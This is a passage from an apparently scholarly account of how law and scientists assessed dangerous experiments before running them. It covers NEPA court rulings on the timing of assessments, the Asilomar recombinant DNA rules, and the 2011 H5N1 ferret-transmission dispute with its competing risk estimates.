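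The Commission agreed to write an impact statement for each major test facility and demonstration plant. The Scientists' Institute for Public Information wanted one for the whole programme, including the effects of a future breeder industry. The Commission replied that statements were meant for particular facilities and that it was too early to predict the effects of an industry that did not exist. A district court agreed with the Commission because the programme was still at the research stage.

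The appeals court reversed that decision. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that an agency must prepare its statement late enough to have meaningful information, but early enough for the information to influence the decision. This is the Collingridge dilemma, seven years before Collingridge's book. To find the right moment, Wright asked four questions:

1. How likely is the technology to become commercially feasible, and how soon?
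2. How much meaningful information is available about its effects and about the alternatives?
3. How far is the programme making commitments that nobody can undo, and closing off other options?
4. How severe will the effects be if the technology succeeds?

The answers all supported preparing a statement immediately. The Commission predicted that by 2000 the country's breeders would match the generating capacity of all its existing power plants. It objected that looking so far ahead required a crystal ball, but the D.C. Circuit replied that the Commission's own studies already contained estimates of how many breeders utilities would build. The Commission could use these to calculate how much radioactive waste the breeders would produce and how much land the waste would need. Meanwhile, the growing investment was likely to restrict the country's later choices.

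According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973), three years of lawsuits under the Act had mostly concerned individual projects, and this ruling extended it to the earliest phases of policy. But the Commission had already chosen the sodium-cooled design, so the court required an assessment after the design but before the industry existed.

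The forecast behind the ruling proved wrong. *A Look at the Present Status of the Breeder Reactor Program* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975) described the programme's difficulties with Congress and several federal agencies. President Carter tried to cancel the planned demonstration plant in 1977, Congress stopped paying for it in 1983, and no breeder industry followed. Under Wright's first question, however, an agency that promises rapid success to win funding still cannot easily claim that it is too early to study the consequences.

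The Supreme Court narrowed this approach in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), a case about coal mining on the Great Plains. It held that judges could not use factors of their own to require a statement before an agency had made a proposal. The D.C. Circuit applied that rule in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Lyng* (1987). It held that the Department of Agriculture needed no statement on its research into larger, faster-growing farm animals, because a decision to concentrate on that subject was not a proposal. Wright's questions are still a useful guide to timing, but an agency can postpone its legal duty by keeping its plans vague.

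### Applying the four questions to a dangerous experiment

Suppose a federal agency proposes a five-year programme to develop a contagious vaccine for wild rats. Researchers would alter a harmless virus so that it spread from rat to rat and protected them against a disease that also kills people. They would spend two years on computer models and cell cultures, build a secure animal laboratory in the third year, infect caged rats in the fourth and release some on an island in the fifth. The virus might change as it spread, or infect other species.

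| Question | Breeder programme | Contagious vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Prospects | Demonstration promised by 1980 | Uncertain, with a first test in year four |
| Information | Official estimates of future plants and waste | Studies of related viruses, and models of their spread |
| Options closing | More than $2 billion in planned spending | A new laboratory in year three, and a virus that nobody could recall |
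| Severity | Large amounts of radioactive waste | Possibly a new disease in animals or people |

Wright did not say how to weigh the answers against one another. The uncertain prospects favor waiting, but the possible severity favors finishing the statement before the third year, while the agency can still choose a vaccine that is delivered in bait and does not spread.

His question about commercial success also doesn't suit this experiment. Breeder reactors would do most of their harm only if they worked and utilities bought them, but the virus could escape in year four even if it failed as a vaccine. A better question for this kind of research would be how soon the researchers could create something dangerous.

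The U.S. Army planned to build an Aerosol Test Facility at its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and opponents sued to stop construction. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that the Army did not need an impact statement for the genetically altered materials it was considering testing there. But the court found the Army's environmental assessment of the facility inadequate, so the Army had to examine the laboratory's risks before building it.

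### An assessment made after the promise

The most detailed ruling on late assessments is the Ninth Circuit's *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), about whaling by the Makah, a tribe in Washington State with a 1,500-year tradition of hunting whales. The Makah stopped in the 1920s, after commercial whalers had nearly wiped out the gray whale. When the whales recovered, the tribe asked the federal government to help it obtain a quota from the International Whaling Commission.

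In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration signed a contract promising to request the quota. Officials agreed to write an environmental assessment only after a lawyer for two conservation groups complained in June 1997. They issued a draft in August, signed a new version of the contract on 13 October, and published their final assessment, which found no significant impact, on 17 October. The whaling commission began its meeting the next day and approved the quota.

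The Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that the assessment came too late. An agency must finish it before making an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and the majority thought the 1996 contract was such a commitment. If the assessment had found serious harm, the agency might have had to break the contract, and the majority considered it "highly likely" that this risk had slanted the result. It ordered a new assessment and required the government to show that the new one was objective if anyone challenged it.

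Judge Andrew Kleinfeld, who dissented, accepted the rule but denied that the government had made an irreversible commitment, because it still had to issue regulations before anyone could hunt. The whaling commission might also have refused the quota, which would have wasted a 200-page assessment. He compared assessing so early to booking a wedding hall before the couple is engaged. He also objected that his colleagues had found nothing wrong with the assessment itself. He argued that every agency knows which answer it wants, and that judges who punish officials for revealing it will only teach them to keep it out of writing.

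Kleinfeld was right that the majority had inferred the bias from the timing rather than demonstrated it. But an assessment can be slanted without containing a false statement, because its authors can leave out awkward questions and a judge may not notice. Under a strict rule on timing, nobody has to prove what officials were thinking. The rule is also easy to follow. The majority pointed out that the agency could have made its promise conditional on the assessment, and a research funder could write the same condition into a grant.

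The tribe killed a whale in May 1999, while the appeal was pending. After the government reapproved whaling based on a second assessment, opponents sued again, and the Ninth Circuit required a full impact statement in *Anderson v. Evans*.

### The first planned release of engineered bacteria

In the D.C. Circuit's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), also written by Wright, NIH had assessed the general hazard early but neglected it when considering a real experiment for approval. In 1976 NIH had banned the release of organisms containing recombinant DNA, genetic material transplanted from one organism to another. In its impact statement that year, it warned that a dangerous organism might multiply and spread, and that ending the experiments would not stop it. Two years later NIH allowed its director to make exceptions to the ban. It wrote no new impact statement and included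 little about the change in its shorter assessments.

In June 1983 the NIH director approved a plan by Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California at Berkeley to apply altered bacteria to plots of potatoes, tomatoes and beans. They hoped to make the crops more resistant to frost. NIH had approved two earlier releases, but practical problems had prevented both, so this would have been the first to take place. Opponents sued, and on 18 May 1984, about a week before the planned start, a district judge blocked the experiment and barred NIH from approving any other releases.

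The D.C. Circuit upheld the halt until NIH completed a proper assessment, but let NIH consider other releases case by case. The court ruled that NIH had not examined the risk with the care the law required, but did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. It quoted a congressional report that called such releases a "low probability, high consequence risk".

One of the three judges, George MacKinnon, agreed with the result but warned that opponents of science were using lawsuits to delay a promising field. Later events gave his warning some support. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld a federal permit to test altered bacteria, but the Berkeley scientists did not run their field test until 1987. The NEPA lawsuit caused only part of that delay, since the scientists also faced new regulations and local opposition.

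### Agencies that judge their own experiments

Even a careful impact statement leaves the agency free to decide how much risk is acceptable. Johnson looked for another law that would let an outsider review that decision but found none.

The Department of Energy mostly regulates the safety of its own research, a power it inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission. Its predecessors buried radioactive waste in cardboard boxes and injected unwitting patients with plutonium. In the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees commercial reactors, studied whether it should take over and concluded that outside regulation would remove an inherent conflict of interest, but the proposal stalled.

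Courts rarely fill gaps in these requirements. The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents to them, and its lawyers invoked this immunity when Walter Wagner asked a court in 1999 to stop RHIC. The Administrative Procedure Act does let people challenge arbitrary agency decisions, but Congress passed it in June 1946, weeks before creating the Atomic Energy Commission, and had in mind agencies that regulate other people, not ones that run experiments. The Act also exempts decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and courts disagree about how far that exemption extends. Wagner sued again in 2000, this time under NEPA, but a judge dismissed the case because of his earlier suit, and no court ever examined whether RHIC was safe enough.

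In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued to stop American participation in the Large Hadron Collider. The United States had paid $531 million towards the machine, less than a tenth of its cost. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed their case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, that September, shortly after the first beams had circulated. She held that the American share was too small to make the collider a major federal action. She added that policy disagreements belonged in the political process, not in a NEPA case. Johnson thinks this gets the order backwards, because impact statements exist to inform that process. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, partly because CERN, not the US government, controlled the machine. NEPA therefore offers little protection against an experiment that many countries share, even though an accident could reach all of them.

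### Whether judges should decide

Johnson wants judges to decide for themselves whether an agency's experiment is too dangerous whenever someone plausibly claims that it could cause an irreversible catastrophe. Congress could explicitly give them this power, but he doubts it would act before a disaster. He therefore urges judges to reinterpret existing law, since they created many of the obstacles themselves.

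Johnson's model is a 1946 case in which a court stopped a mining company from removing the coal pillars that held up the ground beneath a railway. The judges conceded that a derailment was unlikely, but observed that catastrophes happen "at unexpected times and in unforeseen places". Johnson proposes that judges assessing an unfamiliar experiment ask how new the theory is, how long the chain of argument is and how reliable the data are. Lawyers could also force an agency to hand over documents and could expose weaknesses in its experts' work, as the two groups of physicists who reviewed RHIC did in each other's.

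Judges have resisted this role. In 1987 an appeals court rejected claims by people who blamed atmospheric nuclear tests for their injuries, calling itself "ill-equipped" to evaluate the officials' safety decisions. The railway case was also much easier, because mining engineers have seen the ground collapse many times, while nobody has seen a strangelet. Even a judge who understood the science would need a limit on acceptable risk. No statute provides one, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

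Johnson argues that voters and politicians cannot control these risks, partly because people without expertise misjudge small probabilities. The same problem applies to most judges, who have no expertise in physics or virology. He expects the time and procedures of a trial to correct their errors, but he cites no study showing that they do. Lawsuits also tend to come late, because opponents must first hear about a project. Wagner first sued over RHIC in May 1999, seven weeks before a beam made its first full lap.

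Judges are better able to enforce procedure than to decide questions of physics. If a statute required an agency to set a limit and obtain an independent assessment before funding an experiment, a judge could check whether the agency had done both.

### Seven County and the repeal of the rules

The Supreme Court has since told judges to interfere less. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board that approved the railway had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit still found the statement inadequate because the board had not fully examined the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

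All eight justices who took part voted to reverse that decision. The majority told judges to defer substantially to agencies about which effects to study and in how much detail. It held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, even if its own project would foreseeably lead to those projects. A flawed statement is also not enough to block a project unless there is reason to think a better one might have changed the agency's decision.

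This puts the breeder ruling in doubt, because most of the harm Wright considered would have come from power plants that utilities might build decades later. An accident during an experiment, however, is an effect of the project itself, so the agency must still consider it, though a judge will seldom question how well it does so. The remedy in the whaling case would also be harder to obtain today, because the majority set aside an assessment without finding an error in it.

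Congress amended NEPA in 2023, generally giving agencies two years to finish an impact statement and one year to finish an environmental assessment. These deadlines make open-ended studies less likely, but could also cut short work on an unfamiliar hazard.

In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, repealed the NEPA rules it had written for all agencies. The rules had required agencies to begin assessing early, and the Ninth Circuit had relied on that requirement in the whaling case. Since 1986 they had also required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. Agencies now follow the Act itself and their own procedures, and the Department of Energy has moved most of its procedures into non-binding guidance. The Act still requires an agency to include the impact statement in its proposal, so it remains illegal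 to decide first and assess afterwards. But opponents have fewer rules to cite, and judges have less power to intervene.

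## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

The Berkeley scientists who wanted to apply altered bacteria to crops needed NIH's approval under rules that biologists had begun to write for themselves a decade earlier. The rules covered recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Biologists usually put this DNA into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and may also produce the protein it encodes.

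### The experiment that raised the alarm

In December 1970 a graduate student, Janet Mertz, joined Paul Berg's biochemistry laboratory at Stanford University. The group planned to link the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy). According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz wanted to put the combined DNA into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* so that it would make many copies of the viral genes, which she could use to study how tumours begin.

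Mertz described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped, they might carry a cancer-causing gene from person to person. He telephoned Berg, who at first saw no real danger but consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn. Berg's laboratory joined the two kinds of DNA, but nobody put the product into a living cell. When Mertz found a much easier way to make the joined DNA in 1972, she sterilised the result.

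The assessment came after the design but before the experiment, when Berg could still stop without writing off a machine or a building. He and Mertz did lose credit for a discovery. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the technique to clone bacterial genes, and the two men became its legal inventors.

The evidence about the danger was mixed. Millions of people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40 in the 1950s. At a meeting that Berg organised in January 1973, virologists found no sign that these people had more cancer than others, although cancers can take decades to appear. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the director of NIH at the time of the controversy, the virologists also found no proof that any known virus caused cancer in humans. But Berg then had his own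 staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and all of them had been exposed to it, so the virus could evidently get from the bench into people, although none was reported ill.

### The halt of 1974

Boyer announced the first successful cloning at a conference in June 1973. Some listeners were worried enough to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. His committee met for a day in April 1974. Berg recalled that one member, Norton Zinder, challenged the others to show some courage and call for a stop.

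That July the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other viral DNA. The committee also asked NIH to prepare guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

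The committee had no power to enforce any of this. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, scientists in no other discipline had ever voluntarily halted experiments in a new field. The halt lasted about seven months and allowed much of the field's work to continue. It came too late to assess the first cloning experiments in advance, but most of the laboratories that would later use the technique had not yet designed their experiments.

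### Turning estimated risk into design requirements

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They could not measure the risk, and they had stopped the experiments most likely to reveal it. *Trust in Science* presents containment, meaning barriers that keep the organism in the laboratory, as their solution to this problem, because it let them study a possible danger without exposing everyone else to it.

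*Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles. Researchers should make containment an essential part of the experimental design, and its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organisers sorted experiments into four levels.

| Estimated risk | Example | Physical containment | Bacteria and carrier DNA |
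|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, disinfection, no eating or drinking | Ordinary |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets | Ordinary until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | Cloning random pieces of mammalian DNA | Gloves, filters on vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
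| High | Making a highly virulent bacterium resistant to a useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested and confined to the laboratory |

The conference participants wanted some experiments left undone because no available containment was good enough. These included cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacterial culture that could make a harmful product.

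The ranking gave researchers a reason to change their designs. Random pieces of mammalian DNA ranked as a moderate risk because they might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. A researcher who first purified a piece of DNA and showed that it was harmless could work in an ordinary laboratory at the low-risk level instead.

*Biological containment* changed the design more radically. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, urged his colleagues to use bacteria and carrier DNA that could not survive outside the laboratory. Fredrickson recounts that a group of scientists stayed up that night and designed a safer carrier virus on paper by morning. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama then bred a weakened strain of *E. coli*, χ1776. It cannot make an essential ingredient of its cell wall, so it bursts if it grows without a supply from the laboratory. Some early versions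 survived by coating themselves in a sticky sugar, so Curtiss removed their ability to make the sugar. Like Kletz's inherently safer chemical plants, the strain was meant to remain safe even if someone made a mistake.

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. The full NIH Guidelines followed in mid-1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. For a strain such as χ1776, NIH required that no more than about 1 in 100 million cells preserve the inserted DNA under natural conditions. This requirement limited the chance of escape before most experiments had been designed, but it included no estimate of the harm an escape might do. Researchers could trade one kind of barrier for the other. To clone random pieces of monkey or human DNA, they needed either the most secure laboratory and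 a weakened strain, or a slightly less secure laboratory and a strain whose weakness had been confirmed by further tests.

### Testing the feared hazards

*E. coli* K-12, the strain most laboratories used, had lived in culture since the 1920s. Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, two British bacteriologists, presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. In such studies, volunteers swallowed large doses of K-12, and researchers counted the survivors in their faeces. The bacteria usually disappeared within about a week and seldom passed on their plasmids. In 1977, infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed the evidence, including failed attempts to make K-12 dangerous by adding genes from disease-causing bacteria. They concluded that researchers were unlikely to turn it into an epidemic pathogen by accident.

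Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH more directly tested the fear about tumour viruses. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that even a small amount would be detectable. Their team inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids, put these into weakened *E. coli* in a maximum-security laboratory, and gave the live bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. They then checked the mice for antibodies to polyoma, a sign of infection.

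The team published its results in 1979. Live bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA infected none of the mice. Some forms of the recombinant DNA caused infections when injected, especially those with two copies joined end to end, but far less readily than the virus. The experiment was strong evidence against Pollack's scenario for this virus and this host, but it could not rule out harm from other genes in other microbes.

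Biologists also learned in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria seldom make working proteins from unprocessed animal DNA. The discovery came from basic research rather than a safety test, and it removed much of the worry about random pieces of mammalian DNA.

NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978. Over the next few years it moved most work with E. coli K-12 to the lowest level of containment or exempted it from the rules.

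### A sound precaution or a false alarm

Supporters of the strict initial rules can point out that the organisers planned to loosen them. Berg and colleagues wrote that protection should be greater at the beginning and change as methods improved and estimates of the risk changed. NIH eventually loosened the rules, and no recombinant organism from these laboratories caused an epidemic. But if the experiments were harmless, there would have been no epidemic without the rules either. The same reasoning applies to the quarantine of Moon rocks.

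Critics say that the fears were overstated and the precautions expensive. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, called at Asilomar for an end to the halt without the detailed restrictions one panel had proposed. Maxine Singer, another scientist, asked him what had changed in six months. Researchers who wanted to clone random pieces of animal DNA had to compete for scarce secure laboratories. Fredrickson describes about five years of hearings, lawsuits and angry town meetings. In 1973, Francis Black of Yale had warned that safety measures would leave less money for cancer research. He argued that even five or ten deaths among researchers might be a small loss compared with the lives a cure could save. His argument applies to researchers who accept a risk at work, but not to an epidemic among people who never agreed to it.

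Berg himself was reluctant to say whether he regretted raising the alarm, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

Some of the overestimation was avoidable. Evidence that K-12 was feeble was available at Asilomar, and one panel's report included calculations based on it, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb them. When Anderson asked which of that panel's members had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted they had too little. Involving more bacteriologists might have led to milder rules from the start.

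The seven-month halt is easier to defend than the next four years of restrictions. In early 1975 nobody had tested whether bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA could infect an animal, and waiting a few months ruled out few later options. But Berg and colleagues had called for high-priority research on the hazards, and the polyoma results did not appear until four years later. The rules also stayed largely unchanged for more than a year after the Falmouth meeting. Strict initial rules hold back research much less if someone funds the decisive tests early and the regulator acts on the results.

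### Scientists as judges of their own work

On the third day of the conference, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone and that the halt should continue until the public had a say. Participants did not formally discuss the letter. Berg had chosen the guests, nearly all of them scientists working in the field, and Yi reports that critics later faulted them for treating risk as a technical matter and leaving out wider ethical and social questions.

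The scientists also had interests to protect. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Researchers at his university broke the new rules during the race to clone the insulin gene.

The best reply is that these scientists warned of the hazard themselves, even though this held back some of their own work. Few people outside the field could have recognised it in 1971. Unlike the physicists who reviewed RHIC, they recommended restrictions on their own experiments. They let 16 journalists attend, and lawyers at the conference warned them that the government would have the final say.

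Disagreement among the scientists also made the rules stricter. The panel on animal viruses at first proposed to continue under existing safety guidelines for tumour viruses, with a few exceptions. One member, Andrew Lewis, argued in a minority report that researchers should wait for safer carriers. A day later the panel unanimously endorsed biological as well as physical containment for experiments that put DNA from these viruses into bacteria. His dissent shows that insiders can challenge one another, but the outcome depended on Berg having invited him.

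After the conference, NIH became responsible for regulating recombinant DNA research. In 1979 it broadened its advisory committee to include outsiders, but it was still regulating research that it also funded.

The larger omission was misuse, because the organisers' recommendations concern only accidents, even though Mertz's former teacher Ethan Signer had already discussed military uses of genetic engineering in his classes. Governments were dealing with weapons separately, which is one defence of the omission. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. But the treaty had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had scientists at Asilomar, secretly expanded its weapons programme and used genetic engineering in it. Containment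 rules could not have stopped a government that wanted a weapon, and they did nothing to keep people from copying published methods.

### The draft that would replace the Guidelines

NIH has amended the Guidelines many times, sometimes to tighten them. In April 2024 it added minimum containment requirements for organisms with gene drives (NIH, 2024). On 19 August 2026 it proposed replacing the Guidelines. *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026) includes a draft biosafety policy that would cover biomedical laboratory research with any biohazard, including natural pathogens, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease). The present rules apply only when researchers use recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA. The policy would bind any institution that receives NIH money, even on projects that someone else funds.

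A comparison by NIH (2026) lists changes in both directions:

- One member of an institution's biosafety committee could approve some lower-risk work alone, which the current rules forbid.
- NIH would have to approve the first request to lower containment for agents in the two most dangerous risk groups. Local committees could decide later requests for agents that NIH had already approved for lower containment, and all requests for less dangerous ones.
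- Institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, even when the incident was too minor to report to NIH.
- Genetically modified plants, and plant pathogens harmless to people, would no longer be covered.

Local committees would still review most experiments after researchers have designed them, although a researcher who knows the required containment can plan for it. The draft is separate from the funding policy of July 2026, which forbids some experiments. NIH also asked whether its risk groups are still a useful starting point when researchers modify an agent. A risk group describes the original organism, but the experiment may change how dangerous that organism is, and the scientists at Asilomar faced the same difficulty.

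The policy was still a draft when the comment period ended on 19 October 2026. The Guidelines remain in force until a replacement takes effect. Under the draft, that would happen six months after NIH publishes the final version.

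## The bird flu transmission experiments of 2011

At Asilomar, biologists debated experiments that most of them had not yet done. When a similar debate about bird flu began in late 2011, two laboratories had already made the viruses.

H5N1 influenza mainly infects birds. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Health officials worried that it might mutate to do so, and two groups of virologists set out to learn whether it could. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Each group produced an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which virologists use as stand-ins for people because influenza affects both similarly.

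### From grant to publication

The US government paid for both projects. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* traces the money to an NIH grant for an influenza research centre. Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity reviewed both manuscripts in October. The board advises the US government on research that others could misuse.

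The board had no power to block publication. In December it advised the journals to print the papers without the details that would help someone misuse the research, and to share those details only with approved researchers. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that scientists had no precedent for withholding publicly funded results already submitted for publication.

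In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause. They agreed not to make H5N1 more transmissible among mammals or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They still defended the work as safe and important, but wanted to allow time for debate.

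The board met again in March to consider revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June. The researchers extended their pause and ended it in January 2013, a year after announcing it.

### What the board could still prevent

By the time the board saw the manuscripts, both laboratories had already risked an accident, and they still held the viruses. Withholding details could therefore make misuse harder but could not prevent an accident. The researchers' own pause did more to prevent one than the board's advice, because it stopped work with the live viruses for a year.

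Even as a safeguard against misuse, the board's review came late, because Fouchier had already described his results to a conference audience that included at least one reporter. The board also depended on the researchers' account of what they had made. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), quote Michael Imperiale, a board member, who complained in March 2012 that Fouchier's latest description was "not what was in the paper". Imperiale had understood from the manuscript that ferrets died when they caught the virus through the air, but Fouchier was now saying that they had not.

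Journals have since lost some control over what becomes public, because many biologists now post papers online before any journal has reviewed them. *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (Smith and Sandbrink, 2022) cites an analysis in which only 68% of the sites that host such papers screened them in any way before posting. It recommends reviewing the risk when researchers first conceive a project. Some scientists already register their plans publicly before they begin, and a reviewer could check for dangers at that point.

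### Why nobody had reviewed the plans

The idea of reviewing such experiments beforehand was not new. A committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink had proposed it in the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that ought to have approval before they began, namely those that would:

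- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a microbe resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a microbe more harmful
- make it spread more easily
- change the range of species it infects
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn it into a weapon

An experiment to make bird flu spread between mammals belongs on this list. The committee wanted approval decisions to be made by the local biosafety committees that already reviewed recombinant DNA work at some 400 American institutions, with a new national board to guide them.

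The government created the board in 2004 but did not require the reviews. In 2007 the board proposed a process for reviewing dual-use research, but the government took it up only in March 2012, at the height of the dispute over the two papers. The resulting policy covered 15 dangerous agents, including H5N1, and seven kinds of result, including greater transmissibility. Epstein concludes that it would have caught the bird flu experiments if it had existed when the researchers proposed them.

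American and Dutch inspectors regularly visited Fouchier's laboratory, and he says that its staff assess the risks of each study before starting. But inspectors examine how safely a laboratory works, and no general US policy required anyone to decide whether this kind of experiment was worth doing.

The Fink committee's plan might not have stopped the experiments even if the government had fully adopted it. The plan relied on local committees in the United States, while Fouchier worked in Rotterdam. The Fink committee recognised that rules for American researchers alone would achieve little, and called for an international forum to spread similar measures. In its report for the National Research Council, it also favoured better communication between scientists and officials over banning areas of research. A local committee of fellow scientists could have agreed that Fouchier's plan was on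 the list and still approved it.

In February 2013 the US health department moved the review to the funding proposal stage. Before paying for an experiment expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, officials had to confirm that it met seven conditions. One was that no safer method could answer the same question. Another was that the virus could arise in nature, since there is little point in preparing for a disease that only a laboratory could cause.

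### Two estimates of the same risk

The argument about numbers came after the government paused funding for such work in October 2014 and commissioned a risk-benefit study. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who directed a centre for health security, supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) and showed how someone might calculate the risk.

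They began with American records from 2004 to 2010, which showed 4 accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work with dangerous agents at the second-highest level of containment, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. They then put the chance that one infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak at between 5% and 60%. The lower part of that range agrees with a simulation in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, which put the chance at roughly 10% to 20%. Multiplying the infection rate by the chance of an outbreak gives a risk of starting a pandemic of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 for each laboratory-year.

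To estimate deaths, they assumed that the virus would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. Overall, they expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Using a second set of records, from an NIH institute, they expected 10,000 to over 10 million deaths for each year of full-time work by one person.

Their article seems to misstate the lowest death toll from a pandemic as 2 million. Multiplying 24% of seven billion people by 1% gives about 17 million. Only the larger figure fits their lower estimate of 2,000 expected deaths.

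Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that his critics had ignored the precautions in laboratories like his. Using the same American records, he calculated that an infection would escape from his laboratory and spread less than once in 33 billion years, and he called the risk negligible.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million. The table breaks down this difference, assuming, as Fouchier did, that his laboratory had ten workers.

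| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an infection, from past records | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 7,000 | 14 times |
| Sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | Left out | Divides the risk by 10 | 10 times |
| Vaccinated staff | Left out | Divides it by about 3 | 3 times |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | Left out | Divides it by 5 | 5 times |
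| Less virus given off by a vaccinated, treated worker | Left out | Divides it by 100 | 100 times |
| Quarantine | Left out | Divides it by 100 | 100 times |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Left out | Divides it by 2 | 2 times |
| Yearly chance of an escape that spreads | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | About 40 million times |

### How well the inputs hold up

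Lipsitch and Inglesby had acknowledged that their figures might be too high, partly because many of these experiments take place in laboratories with extra protection. Fouchier was right that a realistic estimate should include those precautions, but it is hard to determine how much each one should lower the estimate.

Fouchier's starting rate is lower because none of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses to be below one infection in the whole period. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that, at 95% confidence, a record with no cases allows a rate three times as high. Fouchier had also left out the bacterial infections but counted the years laboratories spent on bacteria. Viruses had infected laboratory workers elsewhere, including in China, Singapore and Taiwan.

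Fouchier acknowledged that the divisor of 10 for better equipment and training was a guess, though he thought it a cautious one. The two divisors of 100 matter much more. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated from clinical studies that drugs and a well-matched vaccine would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious. Quarantine helps only if somebody notices the exposure, and in most past laboratory infections nobody could identify a direct cause. If one infection in ten went unnoticed (an invented figure), quarantine that stopped 99% of the spread from the other nine would reduce the overall risk by a factor of about 9 instead of 100.

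A worker whose exposure went unnoticed would also receive no antiviral drugs. Fouchier's method multiplies the risk reductions from these protections as if each protection could fail only by itself. Three incidents at the CDC in 2014 showed how several can fail together, because staff moved dangerous material out of secure laboratories believing it was safe. The cabinets and trained partners in those laboratories could not protect people in the laboratories that received the material. Fouchier replied that none of these incidents had infected anyone.

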